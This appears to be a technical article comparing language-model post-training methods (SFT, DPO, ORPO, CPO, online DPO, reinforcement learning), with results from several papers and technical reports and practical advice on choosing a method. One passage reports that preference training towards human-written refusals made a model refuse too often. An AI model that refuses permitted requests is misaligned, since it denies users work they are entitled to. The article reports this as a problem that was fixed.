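The SFT term also has drawbacks. DPO's push on the preferred answer shrinks as the model learns the pair, but the SFT push stays at $\alpha/|y^+|$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and an answer of 200 tokens, DPO's push starts at 0.05 and the SFT push at 0.005, and the SFT push becomes larger once the margin passes about three. Cho and colleagues analyse a version that doesn't divide by length, where the SFT push is 1, or 20 times DPO's initial push. They warn that it can cause overfitting and pull the model far from its reference. A value of $\alpha$ that works in one implementation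 may therefore be badly wrong in another.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the SFT term made results worse, even though it kept the preferred solutions more likely. Keeping preferred answers likely evidently does not guarantee better performance. In the third round of training, the preferred and rejected solutions had log-probabilities of −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it, so the term also roughly halved the gap between them.

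### ORPO and CPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged the two stages into one. Their loss adds to the SFT loss on the preferred answer a lightly weighted term that contrasts the two answers' odds, $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. They chose odds because they expected a contrast of plain probabilities to push rejected answers down too hard while the model is still learning the basic task. ORPO needs no reference model, so it takes two forward passes per pair of answers, while DPO takes four.

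After training on UltraFeedback, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 won 6.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO, 0.8 percent with SFT and then DPO, and 0.1 percent with SFT alone. The baselines were weak, though, and with Llama 2 7B, SFT followed by DPO produced a model whose answers the researchers could not evaluate. On Anthropic-HH, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42 percent of the time for a model with 125 million parameters and 71 percent of the time for one with 1.3 billion. However, ORPO models gave less varied answers when they answered the same prompt several times.

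*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) writes CPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, plus a weighted SFT term. A uniform reference gives every answer the same probability, so it cancels out of the loss and takes up no memory. The SFT term comes from requiring the model to stay close, in forward KL divergence, to the distribution of preferred translations. Without a real reference, the contrast uses raw log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. This probably matters less in translation, where two versions of a sentence tend to be about equally long.

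### SFT, DPO and both in a small model

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT and DPO separately and in sequence. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and had about 283,000 training examples. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

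| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

The full sequence did best, but all four results lie within 0.6 points. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and picked the best checkpoint using the same development data they report results on, so the order could be due to chance. Updating all of the model's parameters, instead of a small added set, made a bigger difference, about two points.

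DPO did well without SFT because the task makes the two losses almost identical. If the correct and incorrect labels have scores $s^+$ and $s^-$, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$, and the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$. Feng and Yang's DPO formula leaves out the reference model, so it is $-\log \sigma(\beta(s^+ - s^-))$. With only two possible answers, raising the probability of one always lowers the probability of the other, so SFT already contrasts them. We therefore can't conclude from this result whether DPO can replace SFT for long answers.

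Another experiment used DPO to train GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. DPO on 97 pairs raised the score by 0.19 points, and DPO on 65 pairs from poems outside the SFT data raised it by 0.28. These gains were about as large as the variation in a single model's score from one set of random samples to another. With 325 pairs from only 65 poems, DPO did not help. The score measures overlap with Shakespeare's text, which favours imitation.

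### What developers use each stage for

The *Index SLM Technical Report* of July 2026 describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model that its developers compare mostly with models from 2024 or earlier. They selected fewer than 100,000 SFT examples from a pool of more than ten million, then used over 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The table shows scores out of three on their own test of about 300 prompts.

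| Task | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 |
| Instruction following | 2.143 | 2.178 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 |

The developers describe knowledge as essentially unchanged, but it fell by more than instruction following rose. Writing gained most, as they expected.

In safety training, human-written refusals worked badly as preferred answers for DPO. The SFT model assigned them very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Using the model's own refusals avoided both problems. This is consistent with the argument for running SFT first, since DPO only had to make the model favour answers it could already write.

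*Jais 2* (2026), on Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gives a reason to switch from SFT to DPO. Its developers used more than 20 million SFT examples, but adding more eventually stopped improving instruction following. DPO on over 200,000 pairs improved it further. They also tried GRPO but did not use it in the released models.

*Apertus 1.5* puts preference training after reinforcement learning and also tests the stages separately on the 8-billion-parameter model. In its online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge model picks the best and worst.

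| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval even though no program checked its answers during training. Fresh samples probably explain much of its lead over ordinary DPO, but the two versions also used different judges, and ordinary DPO's fixed pairs came from 24 other models.

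When the developers applied online DPO to the 70-billion-parameter model directly after reinforcement learning, its answers were short and brittle, so they ran DPO on the fixed pairs first. Online DPO uses fresh samples from the model itself, and if the model has stopped writing full answers, the judge has few of them to choose. Answers from other models can provide them. The two DPO stages together raised the model's average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens and its AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, though some of the score increase may come from length alone.

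Some newer pipelines have no stage for preference pairs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a 550-billion-parameter model with SFT, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then on-policy distillation from several specialized teachers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning. Mellum2's developers chose this because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, which avoided the errors of a reward model. These models still learn from contrasts, since both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation lower the probability of some of the model's own outputs.

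The order of the two kinds of training can also vary. *Limite 1B* (2026) began with distillation from a teacher, then ran DPO on about 18,000 pairs, and later used short SFT stages between rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a method

If there are demonstrations but no judge, SFT is the obvious choice, and it is also the cheapest method. It is worth running if the demonstrations are better than what the model already writes or show it something it never does. When more examples stop helping, as happened with Jais 2, training on comparisons is a sensible next step.

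A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs can use DPO, or ORPO if there isn't enough memory for a reference model. Adding an SFT term makes sense when the preferred answers are good enough to imitate and their probability is falling during training. If the preferred answers are poor, the model will learn their faults from the SFT term, so it is safer to remove pairs whose two answers are nearly the same or to use a loss that limits how far training lowers probabilities. Tracking the log-probability of the preferred answers during training helps, but the developer still has to judge the result by accuracy on new prompts.

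If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning needs no judge, provided that the model sometimes succeeds. For tone, writing and other qualities that a program can't check, online DPO is the closest equivalent, but it takes far more computing than training on a fixed dataset. In the smaller Apertus model's run, the model generated 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, or 2.9 million in all, and a 27-billion-parameter judge scored them. That run used 24 computing nodes, a third of them for the judge, and the larger model's run used 144. Both finished in under 12 hours.
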